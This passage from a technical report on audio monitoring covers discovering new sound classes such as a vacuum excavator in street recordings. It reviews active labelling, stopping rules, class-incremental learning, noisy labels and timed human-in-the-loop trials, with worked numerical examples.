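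Searching by machine name also takes listening time. If the city enters the names of 200 machines and a reviewer hears the ten best matches for each, the reviewer hears 2,000 clips. That is twice the average number of random clips needed to find a class that occurs in 0.1% of clips. The list is worthwhile only if a fair number of those machines were used on the street.

*Detect Any Sound* (2025) points out that CLAP, a widely used audio-language model, is also poor at locating a sound in time because it learns to match captions to whole clips. The paper proposes a model trained on individual moments instead.

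A search for "construction noise, no jackhammer" may return jackhammers, because captions rarely mention absent sounds and the text network therefore has few examples from which to learn what "no" means. It is safer to search for "construction machine" and "jackhammer" separately and subtract the second score from the first. An excavator clip that scores 0.40 and 0.25 gets 0.15, while a jackhammer clip that scores 0.45 and 0.50 gets −0.05 and ranks lower.

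Tuning the model on known classes can make it worse at finding new ones. Hanif and Yaqub studied prompt learning, which uses a few labelled clips to adjust the text side of the model. Accuracy rose on the classes used for tuning but often fell on new ones, sometimes below the untuned model's. Their remedy, ZEBRA, combines the scores from before and after tuning. A city that tunes a model on its five known classes should keep the original version to search for new ones.

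A model can sometimes suggest the name for the user. *AuditoryHuM* (Zhong, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) uses language models that accept audio to propose labels for recordings of everyday scenes, with human help. A second model that matches audio to text helps catch invented labels. For the street, a model might propose "industrial suction" for a group of flagged clips, which would give the reviewer a starting point even if the phrase were slightly wrong.

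### Rare classes inside common clusters

A team may want to label only an existing archive, such as last year's recordings. Kurinchi-Vendhan and Beery (2026), in *Finding Needles in the Haystack*, call this transductive active labelling. They measure accuracy over the whole archive, counting a clip as correct if a person has labelled it or the classifier gets it right. The usual inductive measure is accuracy on separate test clips.

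Transductive accuracy and accuracy on new clips can differ greatly for a rare class. Suppose the archive contains eight excavator clips, a reviewer has labelled six of them, and the classifier recognises neither of the other two. Transductive accuracy for excavators is 75%, but accuracy on new excavator clips may be zero. The first figure is the right one for a report on last year's noise, but the second matters more for a live monitor, which has to recognise the excavator when it returns.

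Kurinchi-Vendhan and Beery simulated labelling in batches of ten on six audio collections and three collections of camera-trap photographs, using a simple classifier on fixed embeddings. With a quarter of the marine mammal archive labelled, the classifier was still poor at recognising the rarest fifth of species in test clips, but transductive accuracy (accuracy on the archive itself) was high for the same species. They conclude that the main obstacle for rare classes in an archive is finding the clips, since experts can usually label them once they hear them. This conclusion follows partly from the measure, which assumes that every human label is correct.

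To explain why some clips stay hidden, they divide the embeddings into as many clusters as there are classes and compute a sampling difficulty for each clip i:

d(i) = ρ(i) / π(i).

Here ρ(i) is the average distance between clips in the whole archive divided by the average distance from clip i to the other clips in its cluster, so it is high in a dense cluster. π(i) is the share of those other clips that belong to the same class as clip i.

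Suppose a cluster contains 96 jackhammer clips and five excavator clips, packed twice as densely as the archive overall. For an excavator clip, ρ is 2 and π is 4/100, so the difficulty is 50. For a jackhammer clip, π is 95/100 and the difficulty is 2.1. If the five excavator clips had their own cluster, π would be 1 and their difficulty would be only 4, even if that cluster were twice as dense as the mixed one, so rarity alone doesn't make a clip hard to find.

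Clips with higher difficulty tended to be picked later in the simulations. The correlation between difficulty and the round in which a clip was picked ranged from 0.48 to 0.71, depending on how many of the most difficult clips were included. But the formula needs the true labels, so it can only be used to explain afterwards why a search was slow, not to direct the search. It also fails when a clip's cluster contains no other clips of its class, because π is then zero. This is probably common for the rarest classes.

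How hard new classes are to find depends on the embedding and on how finely the classes are divided. With the same strategy and number of labels, a search using embeddings from Perch 2.0, a model trained on animal sounds, found 62% of the rare marine-mammal clips and 40% of the rare reef sounds. With AudioMAE, a general audio model, it found 31% and 21%. Merging the 32 marine-mammal species into five broad groups reduced the number of especially difficult clips from 47 to six. A city that only needs to know that some new construction machine has arrived therefore has an easier search than one that wants to identify every model of excavator.

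### When to stop listening

Ecologists have long had to decide when a survey has found most of the species at a site. They draw a rarefaction curve, which shows how many species they would expect in smaller random samples of what they have collected. With N labelled clips, of which N(k) belong to class k, the expected number of classes in a random n of them is

Σ [1 − C(N − N(k), n) / C(N, n)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

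Suppose a reviewer has labelled 20 random clips from the street: ten engines, five horns, three dogs, one siren and one vacuum excavator.

| Clips heard | Expected number of classes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 3.9 |
| 15 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 5.0 |

The curve is flattening but still rising. Its slope at the end is the number of classes heard exactly once divided by the number of clips, here 2/20. This is also a standard estimate of the chance that the next random clip will contain a new class, so the reviewer should keep listening. If the next 100 clips included both the siren and the excavator again but no new classes, the estimate would fall to zero, although a very rare class could still be missing.

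The stopping rule from Kurinchi-Vendhan and Beery applies the same idea to clips that a query strategy has chosen. It computes the fraction of newly observed classes in each batch of ten clips, averages it over the last six batches, and treats discovery as complete when the average is below 0.005. If the fraction means new classes per clip, a single new class in six batches gives an average of 0.017, so discovery counts as complete only after 60 clips in a row without a new class. Their hybrid rule also requires the classifier to reach an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out clips before labelling stops.

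They tuned the rules on five collections and tested them on the other four. Stopping when the classifier's predictions settled down required the fewest labels but gave the worst results. Stable predictions can still be wrong, since a classifier that wasn't trained on excavators can consistently label them as jackhammers. The AUROC condition worked best for recordings of ten individual fruit bats, where every class was common. Labelling until new classes stopped turning up recovered more of the rare classes in the reef recordings and in both sets of photographs, but required somewhat more labelling. They recommend the hybrid rule as the default.

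However, 60 clips is a short run for street recordings. If the clips were random, a class that occurs in 0.1% of them would have a 94% chance of being absent from the run. After 60 clips without a discovery, the 95% upper limit on the share of clips from undiscovered classes would be 4.9%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clips without a discovery, or four hours of listening. A good query strategy should need fewer clips, but a run without discoveries may only mean that the strategy keeps choosing the wrong part of the archive, so reviewers also need to hear random clips to check.

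Checking the AUROC condition also requires labelled clips. Kurinchi-Vendhan and Beery set aside 20% of each collection for this, which would be 3,456 clips for a day of five-second windows from one microphone.

### Training a classifier is a different goal

Once a reviewer has found one excavator clip, a second adds nothing to the count of classes found, though twenty more would be very useful for training a classifier. If excavators occur in 0.1% of windows, missing every one lowers the share of all windows labelled correctly by only 0.1 percentage points, so a team that cares about that measure has little reason to look for them. If accuracy is instead averaged over six classes, the same failure lowers it by up to 17 points.

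Zhang and Virtanen simulated labelling for seven kinds of animal sound that their embedding network had not been trained on. The pool had 21,414 ten-second clips, more than 80% of them background noise. Two meerkat calls had only 19 and six clips. Up to 500 clips could be labelled under each strategy, in groups of 50. The table gives mean average precision over five repeats. The runs in the last two columns began with five labelled examples of every class, and these examples count towards the totals.

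| Strategy | 50 labels, no examples | 500 labels, no examples | 50 labels, with examples | 500 labels, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26% | 48% | 58% | 67% |
| Model disagreement | 19% | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| Farthest-first | 43% | 61% | 57% | 65% |
| Hybrid | 38% | 68% | 57% | 71% |

The hybrid begins with farthest-first selection and then switches to disagreement, breaking ties by distance. With no starting examples, it reached 68% after 500 labels, not far below the 75% from labelling the entire pool. It also picked more clips of the two rare meerkat calls than random selection or disagreement alone did.

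The starting examples made a bigger difference than the choice of strategy. Random selection with starting examples reached 67%, almost the same as the hybrid without them. Most of the hybrid's advantage therefore seems to come from finding the first few clips of each class. In practice, starting examples would be very hard to obtain. One meerkat call has only six clips in the pool, and a person listening at random would hear about 15,000 clips on average before finding five of them. For an unknown class, the relevant columns are therefore those without starting examples.

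Results from the 2026 BioDCASE competition support combining strategies. McEwen and colleagues ran 14 methods on three collections of bird recordings and one of Antarctic whales, with 500 labels for each. They scored the methods by mean average precision averaged over the whole labelling process, so early gains counted. Random selection scored 0.401, and two entries scored lower. Uncertainty sampling scored 0.408, farthest-first selection 0.464 and the winner 0.507.

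The winning method scores each clip by adding the classifier's uncertainty about it to its distance from the nearest labelled clip. It ignores uncertainty until the classifier is fairly confident, and never weights it more heavily than distance. It also avoids choosing similar clips for the same batch. Its gain over random selection was 67% on birds of the Sierra Nevada, where labels were sparse, and 8% on the whales, so a city shouldn't expect a particular gain before trying the method on its own recordings.

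The competition was a weak test of finding very rare classes, because the organisers removed bird species with fewer than three labelled segments. They did this so that each species could appear in the training, validation and test data. In one collection, this removed seven of the 48 species. A strategy that was excellent at finding a species with only one recording would therefore have gained nothing from that ability.

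### A separate classifier for each street microphone

In those simulations the whole archive is available from the start, whereas a street monitor receives its audio gradually. Lindsey and colleagues had already simulated gradual arrival in 2023, with recordings from New York. They treated each of 47 microphones as a separate environment and ordered its clips by time. Each microphone's classifier started with eight labelled clips. For every 30 new clips, or five minutes of audio, the software chose the five with the most uncertain energy scores, received their labels, retrained the classifier, and classified the other 25.

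This used 3,291 labels, compared with 17,846 for ordinary training. The miss rate was 19.8% instead of 16.6%, and the false-alarm rate was 25.2% instead of 18.7%, though the two systems were tested on different clips. A separate classifier for each microphone can adapt to that microphone and its street, which should reduce domain shift problems. But a reviewer who identifies an excavator at one microphone may have to identify it again at the other 46, unless the software shares the label.

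All the classifiers had speech, the target, as a class from the start, so the experiment doesn't measure the discovery of new classes. Labelling five clips in every 30 is also too much for continuous monitoring, because it would mean 1,440 clips a day from one microphone, or almost two hours of listening. In a second test, on detecting live speech in rooms, the team labelled only 40 seconds of audio per hour and got much lower error rates, but speech is probably easier to pick out in a room than on a street.

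### Wrong, slow and missing answers

The simulated reviewer in all these experiments answers every question correctly and immediately. A real reviewer who recognises the excavator only half the time will need twice as many excavator clips, on average, before reporting it. Falsely reporting new classes interferes with the stopping rule. If a reviewer does this once in every 50 clips, the chance of getting through 60 clips without a false discovery is only 30%, and labelling may continue long after the reviewer has found all the real classes.

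Delay matters most for the street system, which is designed to receive five labels before the next five minutes of audio arrive. If a reviewer works through the queue once a day, 288 five-minute sessions will pass before the classifier is first updated, and the software may queue clips of the same excavator in dozens of them.

The number of labels also doesn't measure the effort of labelling. In BioDCASE, uncertainty sampling chose clips with an average of 2.5 labels each, compared with 1.9 for random selection, and clips with more overlapping species probably take longer to label. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell warn that strategies designed to get the most information from each label can also require the most effort per label. They found only seven studies that reported a reduction in labels against a random baseline. The average reduction was 64%, but the reduction in hours could be considerably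 smaller.

Real annotators sometimes skip clips, and each skipped clip uses up part of the budget without producing a label. This can't happen in a simulation, because people have already labelled the whole collection. Sounds that the original annotators didn't notice or couldn't name are either missing from the collection or labelled as background, so a strategy that finds one gets no credit for it.

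## Adding a new class without losing the old ones

Suppose a reviewer has named the vacuum excavator and picked out five clips of it, and the engineers now want a monitor that recognises six classes. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses accuracy on old classes when it trains on new ones. This loss can be severe even when training replays old examples. Pham and colleagues' detector used replay, but its F1 on its first classes still roughly halved after one addition.

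### A new mean beside an old one

The method that needs the least compute keeps the network frozen, averages the new class's five embeddings, and adds the result to the list of class means. The old means don't change because the network isn't retrained. But the classifier can still mistake clips from a class with similar embeddings for the new one.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers. Engine clips average (0, 0) and jackhammer clips average (4, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The five excavator clips average (4, 3). A jackhammer clip at (4, 2) is 2 units from the jackhammer mean and 4.5 from the engine mean, so the old monitor labels it correctly. But it is only 1 unit from the excavator mean, so the new monitor mislabels it as an excavator.

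The boundary between the two classes runs halfway between their means, at a height of 1.5, and 6.7% of jackhammer clips lie above it. If the street produces 500 jackhammer windows and 17 excavator windows a day, the monitor will log 33 jackhammers as excavators and 16 excavators correctly, so two thirds of the excavator entries will be wrong. Engineers who know roughly how rare excavators are can use Bayes' rule to move the boundary to about 2.6. The excavator entries would then consist of 11 real excavator windows and two jackhammer windows.

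### Why a new output overwrites the old ones

Engineers can instead give the last layer a sixth output and train it. One training step on a clip with embedding z changes the weights of each class k by

η × (1 − p(k)) × z if the clip belongs to class k, and −η × p(k) × z if it does not,

where η is the step size. If all the training clips are excavators, every step pushes the old classes' weights away from z. This lowers the jackhammer score of any sound whose embedding has a positive dot product with z. Many networks produce embeddings without negative numbers, so that includes nearly every sound. Training can end with a classifier that answers "excavator" to everything, which fits five excavator clips perfectly.

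Replay prevents a classifier from forgetting old classes by mixing stored examples of them into the training. *Continual Learning for Acoustic Event Classification* describes choosing which examples to keep as the key step, because retraining on everything takes too long on a small device. In *Continual Learning of New Sound Classes using Generative Replay*, Wang, Subakan and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to generate spectrograms of the old classes. A generator 4% of the size of the past training data worked as well as keeping 20% of that data.

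A city with 50 clips of each of five classes can keep all 250 and retrain the last layer on old and new clips together, which is quick. Replay from a small store makes more sense when privacy rules force the city to delete recordings because street audio can contain speech.

Fine-tuning also changes the deeper layers. This can help if the frozen embedding doesn't separate excavators from jackhammers, but it changes the embeddings of all the old clips too. The engineers then have to recompute every class mean from stored audio, which they can't do for recordings they have deleted.

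### Fifty sounds in five stages

Mulimani and Mesaros compared several of these methods on ESC-50, a collection of 50 everyday sounds with 40 five-second clips each. They used 24 clips per class for training and added the classes in five stages of ten. At each stage, the learner had no access to clips from earlier stages. The embeddings came from a frozen pre-trained network. Forgetting here is the drop from a stage's best earlier accuracy to its final accuracy, averaged over the stages.

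| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, trained on each stage in turn | 36.1% | 67.9 points |
| Class means | 88.5% | 2.4 points |
| Running totals | 93.4% | 2.5 points |
| Linear layer, trained on all 50 classes at once | 91.5% | none possible |

The first and last rows use the same embeddings and the same type of classifier, so the embeddings still contained the information needed to recognise the old classes. Training the last layer made the classifier worse at recognising them.

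The running totals are the per-class sums K and the shared matrix G from the test on nine cities, where this method also did best. A new class adds a column to K, and its clips add to G. Sums don't depend on the order of their terms, so adding the classes in five stages gives the same classifier as adding them all at once, if the stabilising constant is the same.

Adding cities caused much less forgetting than adding classes, probably because every city supplied examples of all ten scenes, so no class went without training for long. When the linear layer was trained on nine cities in turn, its forgetting was 10.2 points and it finished at 53.5%, about eight points below the running totals.

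Storing only statistics can take more space than storing the embeddings. G has 8,192 rows and columns, or 67 million numbers, while the embeddings of all 1,200 training clips would contain 2.5 million. For a small collection, the better reason to keep running totals is that the city can then delete the individual recordings.

### Five clips per class

Twenty-four clips of a newly discovered machine is a lot by the standards of few-shot class-incremental learning, which assumes about five. *Few-shot Class-incremental Audio Classification Using Adaptively-refined Prototypes* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) trains a module that adjusts the class means to make them easier to tell apart. This is aimed at conflicts like the one between the excavator and the jackhammer.

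Abu Ayoub, Mualem and Korman (2026), in *SPECTRA*, allow no large starting set at all. Every session, including the first, brings five new classes with five clips each. Their system, also called SPECTRA, passes each embedding from a frozen audio-language model through a small trainable adapter. To keep the adapter from forgetting, the software generates artificial embeddings of the old classes:

x = μ + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + z₃u₃.

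Here μ is the class mean, u₁ to u₃ are the three directions in which the class's five stored embeddings vary most, and each z is a random number with the same spread as the stored embeddings along the corresponding direction. If excavator clips vary mainly with engine speed, the artificial embeddings will too. Random noise of equal total size would spread over all 1,024 dimensions, most of which are unrelated to excavators.

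The table gives accuracy over all the classes learned so far, averaged over 50 runs.

| Collection | 5 classes | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument notes | 98.1% | 97.3% | 96.8% | 95.5% | 94.9% |
| Sound events | 82.2% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 66.2% | 63.5% |

The paper treats the fall in accuracy from first to last session as a measure of forgetting, but 25 classes are also harder to tell apart than five. A second experiment, with ten classes per session, helps separate the two causes. On sound events, SPECTRA scored 74.1% when it learned ten classes at once and 74.4% when it learned them in two sessions. With 20 classes, it scored 65.9% after two sessions and 66.2% after four. Extra sessions therefore made almost no difference to accuracy, and nearly all of the fall seems to come from the growing number of classes. With 80 classes, accuracy was 48.7%.

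This also explains why the artificial embeddings made little difference to accuracy on sound events, raising the average only from 70.5% to 71.1%. Round random noise reached 70.8%. The comparisons leave out the obvious alternative of replaying the five stored embeddings.

At test time, SPECTRA also adjusts the class means using the whole batch of unlabelled clips, assuming that the batch divides evenly among the classes. A street with 500 jackhammer windows and 17 excavator windows violates that assumption, so a city should leave this step out. The step added only about half a point on sound events.

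*Who calls the shots?* (Wang, Bryan and colleagues, 2021) found no rule for choosing clips that was best for every model and method. The reviewer should still take the five clips from different visits if there has been more than one, because clips from a single afternoon share a microphone, a street and a background. In the SpurAudio tests by Abu Ayoub and colleagues, accuracy on changed backgrounds fell further below accuracy on unchanged ones as the link between class and background grew stronger.

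### Old sounds in the new clips

Sounds overlap in street clips, which causes a form of forgetting that single-label tests can't detect. A reviewer who labels the excavator in a clip may not label the siren behind it. If the training software treats the missing label as "no siren", the classifier learns to ignore sirens.

Luo, Xiao and Dang (2026), in *Exemplar-Free Analytic Learning for Multi-Label Audio Class-Incremental Learning*, tested this on 50 common classes from AudioSet-R, a collection of ten-second clips. They trained a network on the first 30 classes, froze it, and added the other 20 in four stages of five. Each stage supplied labels only for its new classes. The table gives mean average precision over all 50 classes after the last stage.

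| Method | Final score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on each stage | 15.3 |
| Fine-tuning while imitating the old model's outputs | 27.0 |
| Running totals, old classes marked absent | 38.4 |
| Running totals, old classes scored by the old model (ALMA) | 39.1 |
| Retraining on all the data at every stage | 40.9 |

ALMA, the full method, stores no recordings and scores within two points of retraining. When the network started with ten classes and gained 40 more in eight stages, ALMA scored 34.5, about seven points below retraining. A network frozen after ten classes has probably not learned to represent many of the later sounds.

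Under Luo and colleagues' formula, marking the old classes absent in the new clips can change those classes' weights, although they write that it does not. With one feature, and ignoring the small stabilising constant, the weight of the siren class is C/A, where C is the sum of feature times label over the training clips and A is the sum of the squared feature. If C = 8 and A = 10, the weight is 0.8. New clips with siren marked absent add nothing to C, so if they add 10 to A, the weight falls to 8/20 = 0.4. ALMA instead uses the old model's scores as labels. These add 0.8 × 10 = 8 to C, so the weight stays at 16/20 = 0.8.

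This correction improved their results by less than one point, partly because average precision depends only on how a class ranks the clips. Halving every siren score, for example, would not change the ranking. But in deployment, a siren that used to score 0.8 would now score 0.4, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would stop reporting it.

### A classifier that adds classes by itself

In *Open-Set Evolving Acoustic Scene Classification System*, Saki, Guo and colleagues (2019) built a system that finds and adds new classes without a reviewer. It works on ten-second clips.

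1. Average the OpenL3 embeddings over the clip and check whether the result falls inside the sphere that describes any known class. To smooth out errors, take the majority of three decisions.
2. If it falls outside every sphere, store it in a buffer.
3. Put it in a group if its cosine similarity exceeds 0.85 both with the group's centre and with each of several randomly chosen members. Otherwise, start a new group.
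4. When a group outgrows a set size, fit a sphere around it and add it as a class. The experiments used 30 clips, or five minutes of sound.

The system started with five household scenes and then received clips from these and seven others, in ten shuffled runs. At the end, it correctly labelled 91% to 98% of the clips for six of the seven new scenes. This is one of the few audio experiments in which the same system rejects unknown sounds, groups them and learns them, so errors in one step affect the next.

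In some runs, the system split "music" into several classes because the first sphere covered only one kind of music and rejected the others. The system recognised only 20% of "working" clips and assigned 29% to "absence", probably because a person working quietly sounds much like an empty room. Among the original scenes, accuracy on "eating" fell from 96% to 82%. About half of the clips behind that drop went to the new "absence" and "working" classes, much as jackhammer clips went to the excavator class.

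A human label would fix the first problem. A reviewer can say that two groups are both music. If the automatic system would add a tight group of unfamiliar clips as a new class, a reviewer can say that they are jackhammers recorded on a new microphone. The reviewer can also decide that a rattling shutter doesn't matter to the city. But a reviewer who has only the audio may be no better than the system at telling quiet work from an empty room.

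Human labels can also help when a sound is too brief or rare to fill the group of 30 similar clips that the automatic system needs before it adds a class. A reviewer could name the excavator after hearing one clip.

### Thresholds, scores and tests after an update

Adding a sixth class can change the novelty scores of clips that don't belong to it. Suppose a faint jackhammer clip has logits of 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the new excavator output adds another 0. The sum of the exponentials rises from 13.11 to 14.11, so the top softmax probability falls from 0.56 to 0.52 and the clip looks more novel. Its energy falls from −2.57 to −2.65, so by that score it looks less novel. Adding a class mean can only reduce the distance to the nearest mean or leave it unchanged. With the old thresholds, softmax would therefore tend to send more known clips to the reviewer, while energy and distance would tend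 to send fewer clips of every kind, including unknown ones.

Jleed tested a loop that rejects unfamiliar office sounds, stores them, collects simulated user labels and adds the sounds as new classes. The rejection rule compares the top class probability with the others. Jleed chose the rule's threshold once, at 2.1, and performance gradually dropped as the number of known classes grew from four to 11. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop readjusting the threshold would have prevented.

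A new threshold can't correct novelty scores that have become worse at separating known from unknown inputs. In *OpenCIL*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2024) combined 15 novelty detection methods with four incremental learners and tested them on photographs. Detection deteriorated as the learners gained classes, because their confidence in old classes fell, making old images look unknown, and because they assigned unknown images to the newest classes with high confidence. Better classification didn't guarantee better detection. On a collection with 1,000 classes, one learner had an average accuracy of 52.2% and a detection AUROC of 67.0, while another had 49.6% and 69.4.

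Miao and colleagues reduced both problems by training an extra classifier on blended images. Blends of two new classes stood in for unknowns, and blends of old and new images gave the old classes more examples. With one learner on 100 classes of small photographs, this method reached an AUROC of 74.2, compared with 70.4 for the plain energy score. These learners change the whole network at each stage, so both problems may be smaller for a monitor with a frozen embedding.

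After each update, the city should recompute every score that depends on the list of classes and reset the threshold using recent clips from each microphone. It should also remove any excavator clips from its reject examples and check older training clips, because any with an excavator in the background are now missing a label.

The old classes should keep the same test clips, so that a fall in their accuracy indicates forgetting and not a harder test. Excavators move from the unknown part of the test set to the known part, and their test clips should come from visits that supplied no training data. The city then needs another held-out class to check whether the updated monitor still rejects unknown sounds.

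### Wrong labels and missed clips

With only five clips, one labelling mistake can noticeably increase errors. If one of the excavator clips is really a typical jackhammer, the new mean moves from (4, 3) to (4, 2.4) and the boundary drops from 1.5 to 1.2. The share of jackhammers logged as excavators then rises from 6.7% to 11.5%.

*Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels* (Liang, Rangrej and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of wrong labels on photograph classification, with five classes and five examples of each. A classifier using class means was 68.3% accurate with correct labels, 62.4% with one wrong label in each class and 51.4% with two. If both wrong examples came from the same other class, as they might when a reviewer keeps confusing two machines, accuracy fell to 47.8%.

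Removing the one wrong example from each class, without replacing it, brought accuracy back up to 66.1%. By these figures, a doubtful example is worth discarding if the chance that it is wrong is more than about 37%. Using a median instead of a mean improved accuracy by less than a percentage point. A network trained to give suspicious examples less weight reached 65.1% with one wrong label per class.

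The best classifier for noisy labels may depend on the number of clips. In the same tests, nearest-neighbour classifiers did worse than class means. But *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels* (2024) found that nearest-neighbour methods clearly beat linear layers when each class had about 50 photographs, some 8% of them mislabelled. With that many examples, correctly labelled neighbours can outvote a mislabelled one.

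The evidence for audio is more limited. *VocSim* (2025) reports that randomly changing 10% of the labels in one set of recordings cut nearest-neighbour precision by 19.2%. Most of this drop is expected, because the measure checks whether a clip and its nearest neighbour have the same label, and the chance that both labels are unchanged is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the test labels were correct, the drop would be closer to 10%.

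Some methods of adding classes also let labelling mistakes persist. A mislabelled clip in a replay store is reused in every later update, and *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay* (2021) found that wrong labels sped up forgetting on images. With running totals, engineers correct a label by subtracting the clip's features from one column of K and adding them to another, which they can't do if they have deleted the clip and its embedding. ALMA may add errors because it trains on the old model's guesses about which old sounds are present.

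None of these experiments measures how a reviewer's mistakes affect a sound classifier as it gains classes. Mulimani and Mesaros, SPECTRA and ALMA use the dataset's own labels for the new classes, and none tests how a system would find those classes. Saki and colleagues connect finding new classes to adding them, but without a human reviewer.

How the clips were found can also bias a class, even when every label is correct. Suppose excavator clips scatter around a height of 3 and the detector flags only those above 2. It catches 84% of the excavator clips, but the flagged clips have an average height of 3.3 because those that most resemble jackhammers never reach the reviewer. The boundary moves up to 1.64, and the share of excavators that the monitor logs as jackhammers rises from 6.7% to 8.7%. The reviewer could correct this by also labelling excavator clips found in the random sample of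 unflagged audio.

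## Timed trials with human reviewers

A few research teams have timed people as they labelled recordings, mostly for wildlife monitoring. In most of these trials, the researchers started with an example of a sound, searched an archive for similar clips, and trained a classifier on the reviewer's answers about those clips.

### Searching an archive from one example

Dumoulin, Stretcu and colleagues (2025), in *The Search for Squawk*, call this procedure agile modelling. It works as follows.

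1. A pre-trained network turns every five-second window of the archive into an embedding of 1,280 numbers. The software stores these embeddings, and the network never changes afterwards.
2. The user supplies one clip of the target sound. The software computes its embedding q and ranks every stored embedding z by the inner product q·z, which is high when the two are alike. This is vector search. The reviewer listens to the top results and marks each as target or not.
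3. The software trains a linear classifier on the marked clips. It gives each window the probability 1/(1 + exp(−(w·z + b))), where w holds one weight for each number in the embedding and b is a constant.
4. The software scores the whole archive and plots the scores. The reviewer labels more clips, either the highest-scoring ones or those near a chosen score. The software then retrains the classifier, and this step repeats until the results are good enough.

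This is fast because the network is frozen. If the network changed, the software would have to recompute every embedding, which can take days for a large archive. Training the linear classifier usually takes less than a minute, and a personal computer can search more than a million embeddings a second. A year of audio from the street microphone makes 6.3 million windows, so one search for the vacuum excavator would take about six seconds.

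Inner products give higher scores to embeddings with larger magnitudes. If q is (2, 1), a clip with the same embedding scores 5, but a clip at (4, 0) scores 8. This made little difference in simulations by Dumoulin and colleagues, where ranking by distance or by direction alone worked about equally well.

### Three field projects

Ecologists tried the method on three problems. In Hawai‘i, they wanted to detect adults and juveniles of two endangered birds, the ‘akiapōlā‘au and the ‘alawī. On an Indonesian reef, they wanted to count fish sounds. On Christmas Island, they surveyed three birds for which almost no training recordings existed.

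| Project | Classifiers listed | Review time for each | Seconds per clip | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coral reef | 7 | 20 to 41 minutes | 2.8 to 8.3 | 0.968 to 1.000 |
| Christmas Island | 3 | 25 to 43 minutes | 6.6 to 10.4 | 0.955 to 1.000 |
| Hawai‘i | 4 | 1.6 to 4.2 hours | 2.0 to 5.9 | 0.826 to 0.982 |

Clips with the target sound are the positives for these AUROCs. For the reef, the paper's text gives nine fish sounds, 3.09 hours of labelling and a minimum AUROC of 0.98, but its table lists seven sounds and a minimum of 0.968. The times for those seven add up to 3.09 hours, so the total probably leaves out the other two.

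The overall average was 4.79 seconds per clip, the pace assumed above for the street monitor. That average seems to give each classifier roughly equal weight. Dividing the total time by the total number of clips gives about 2.9 seconds, because the Hawaiian team reviewed most of the clips and worked quickly. All these reviewers were answering a yes-or-no question about one familiar target, so a person who has to identify an unfamiliar sound will probably need longer.

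Reviewers checked about 200 to 450 clips for each reef and Christmas Island classifier. The Hawaiian team kept searching until it had 500 or 1,000 positive clips per class, which meant hearing between 1,000 and 7,500, and then trained each classifier once. The two ‘alawī classifiers were the weakest of all, with AUROCs of 0.826 and 0.886. This is some evidence that repeated review helps, but the ‘alawī is also harder to detect because it sounds like other honeycreepers. Reviewers often found one of those, the Hawai‘i ‘amakihi, among the adult classifier's highest-scoring clips. Another round of training could have used those clips as negative examples.

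Even so, each ‘alawī classifier's 100 highest-scoring clips from recordings it had not trained on were all correct. Such a classifier can confirm that the bird is present, though it would miss many calls at a threshold strict enough to exclude other species.

To estimate how common a sound was, the teams divided each archive into score bands: the bottom half, the next quarter, the next eighth and so on. They labelled some clips from each band and added up

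share of clips with the target = Σ (share of the archive in band b) × (share of labelled clips in b with the target).

Suppose there are three bands, holding the bottom half, the next quarter and the top quarter of the clips, and a reviewer who checks 20 clips from each finds the target in 0, 1 and 12 of them. The estimated share of clips containing the target is 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.60, or about 16%. The same labels can be used to estimate AUROC. The method is less suitable for rare sounds, because even if none of the 20 clips from the bottom half contains the target, up to 14% of that half plausibly could.

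On Christmas Island, the classifiers were trained on recordings made between May and October 2023. Their accuracy did not differ noticeably on a second deployment, which ran until July 2024. This is encouraging for a monitor that has to work through the seasons, but it is weaker evidence that the classifiers would work in new places, because both deployments were on the same island. The target sounds were also fairly common. The rarest, the emerald dove, was in about 4% of clips, compared with 0.1% for unknown sounds on the example street.

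### How much faster than listening through

The Hawaiian team also timed manual scanning against vector search on seven hours of recordings, looking for the red-billed leiothrix, a common introduced bird. Scanning the recordings by hand and drawing a box around each song took over four hours and produced 137 positive samples. Reviewing the top 500 results of one vector search took less than 20 minutes and produced 472 positive samples. Dumoulin and colleagues conclude that search was 43 times faster per positive sample.

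However, the search counted five-second windows while the manual scan counted boxes, and one long box could cover several windows. If both methods found the same songs, they should be compared by total time, by which search was about 13 times faster.

Part of the gain also came from the simpler task. Of the 5,040 windows in the seven hours, at least 472 (9%) contained the bird, so a reviewer who answered yes or no to 500 random windows would have found about 47 or more. Search improved on that by a factor of ten at most, and the remaining factor of four came from not having to scan whole recordings and draw boxes. For a rarer sound, search could beat random listening by much more if the embedding places the sound's clips close together. But a reviewer who stops after 500 results doesn't know how many songs remain, whereas the manual scan covered all seven hours.

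### Which clips to label next

Dumoulin and colleagues compared query strategies by simulation, using three fully labelled collections of bird and frog recordings. They started each run with one random clip of the target species, revealed labels in rounds of 50, and measured AUROC after 100 labels. Combining the three collections with ten types of embedding, four strategies and ten repeats gave 1,200 simulations.

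For the most common two thirds of species, drawing clips from all the score bands worked better than choosing only the most or least confident ones. For the rarest third, the most confident clips were often the best choice, because the main difficulty was finding any positive clips. Taking the ten highest-scoring clips and filling the rest of the round from the bands worked well regardless of how common the species was.

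The choice of embedding also mattered, and recent networks trained on birdsong clearly outperformed general ones trained on YouTube audio. None of the simulated targets was a machine, so a city can't conclude from this that it needs a birdsong network.

For a species with two kinds of call, starting the search with one example of each made the less common call easier to find and barely hindered the search for the other. On the street, the equivalent would be to search with one clip of the excavator idling and another of it sucking up soil.

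### Fish sounds in the North Sea

Bordoux, Parcerisas and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid fish sound detection using human-in-the-loop deep learning*, tested the method on two much rarer sounds, both probably from fish. One was a short falling tone from a Dutch harbour. The other, from Belgian waters, was a series of rapid pulses that researchers call "Jackhammer". The tone occurred in 47 of the 7,198 windows in a ten-hour test set, and the pulses in 18 of 7,320.

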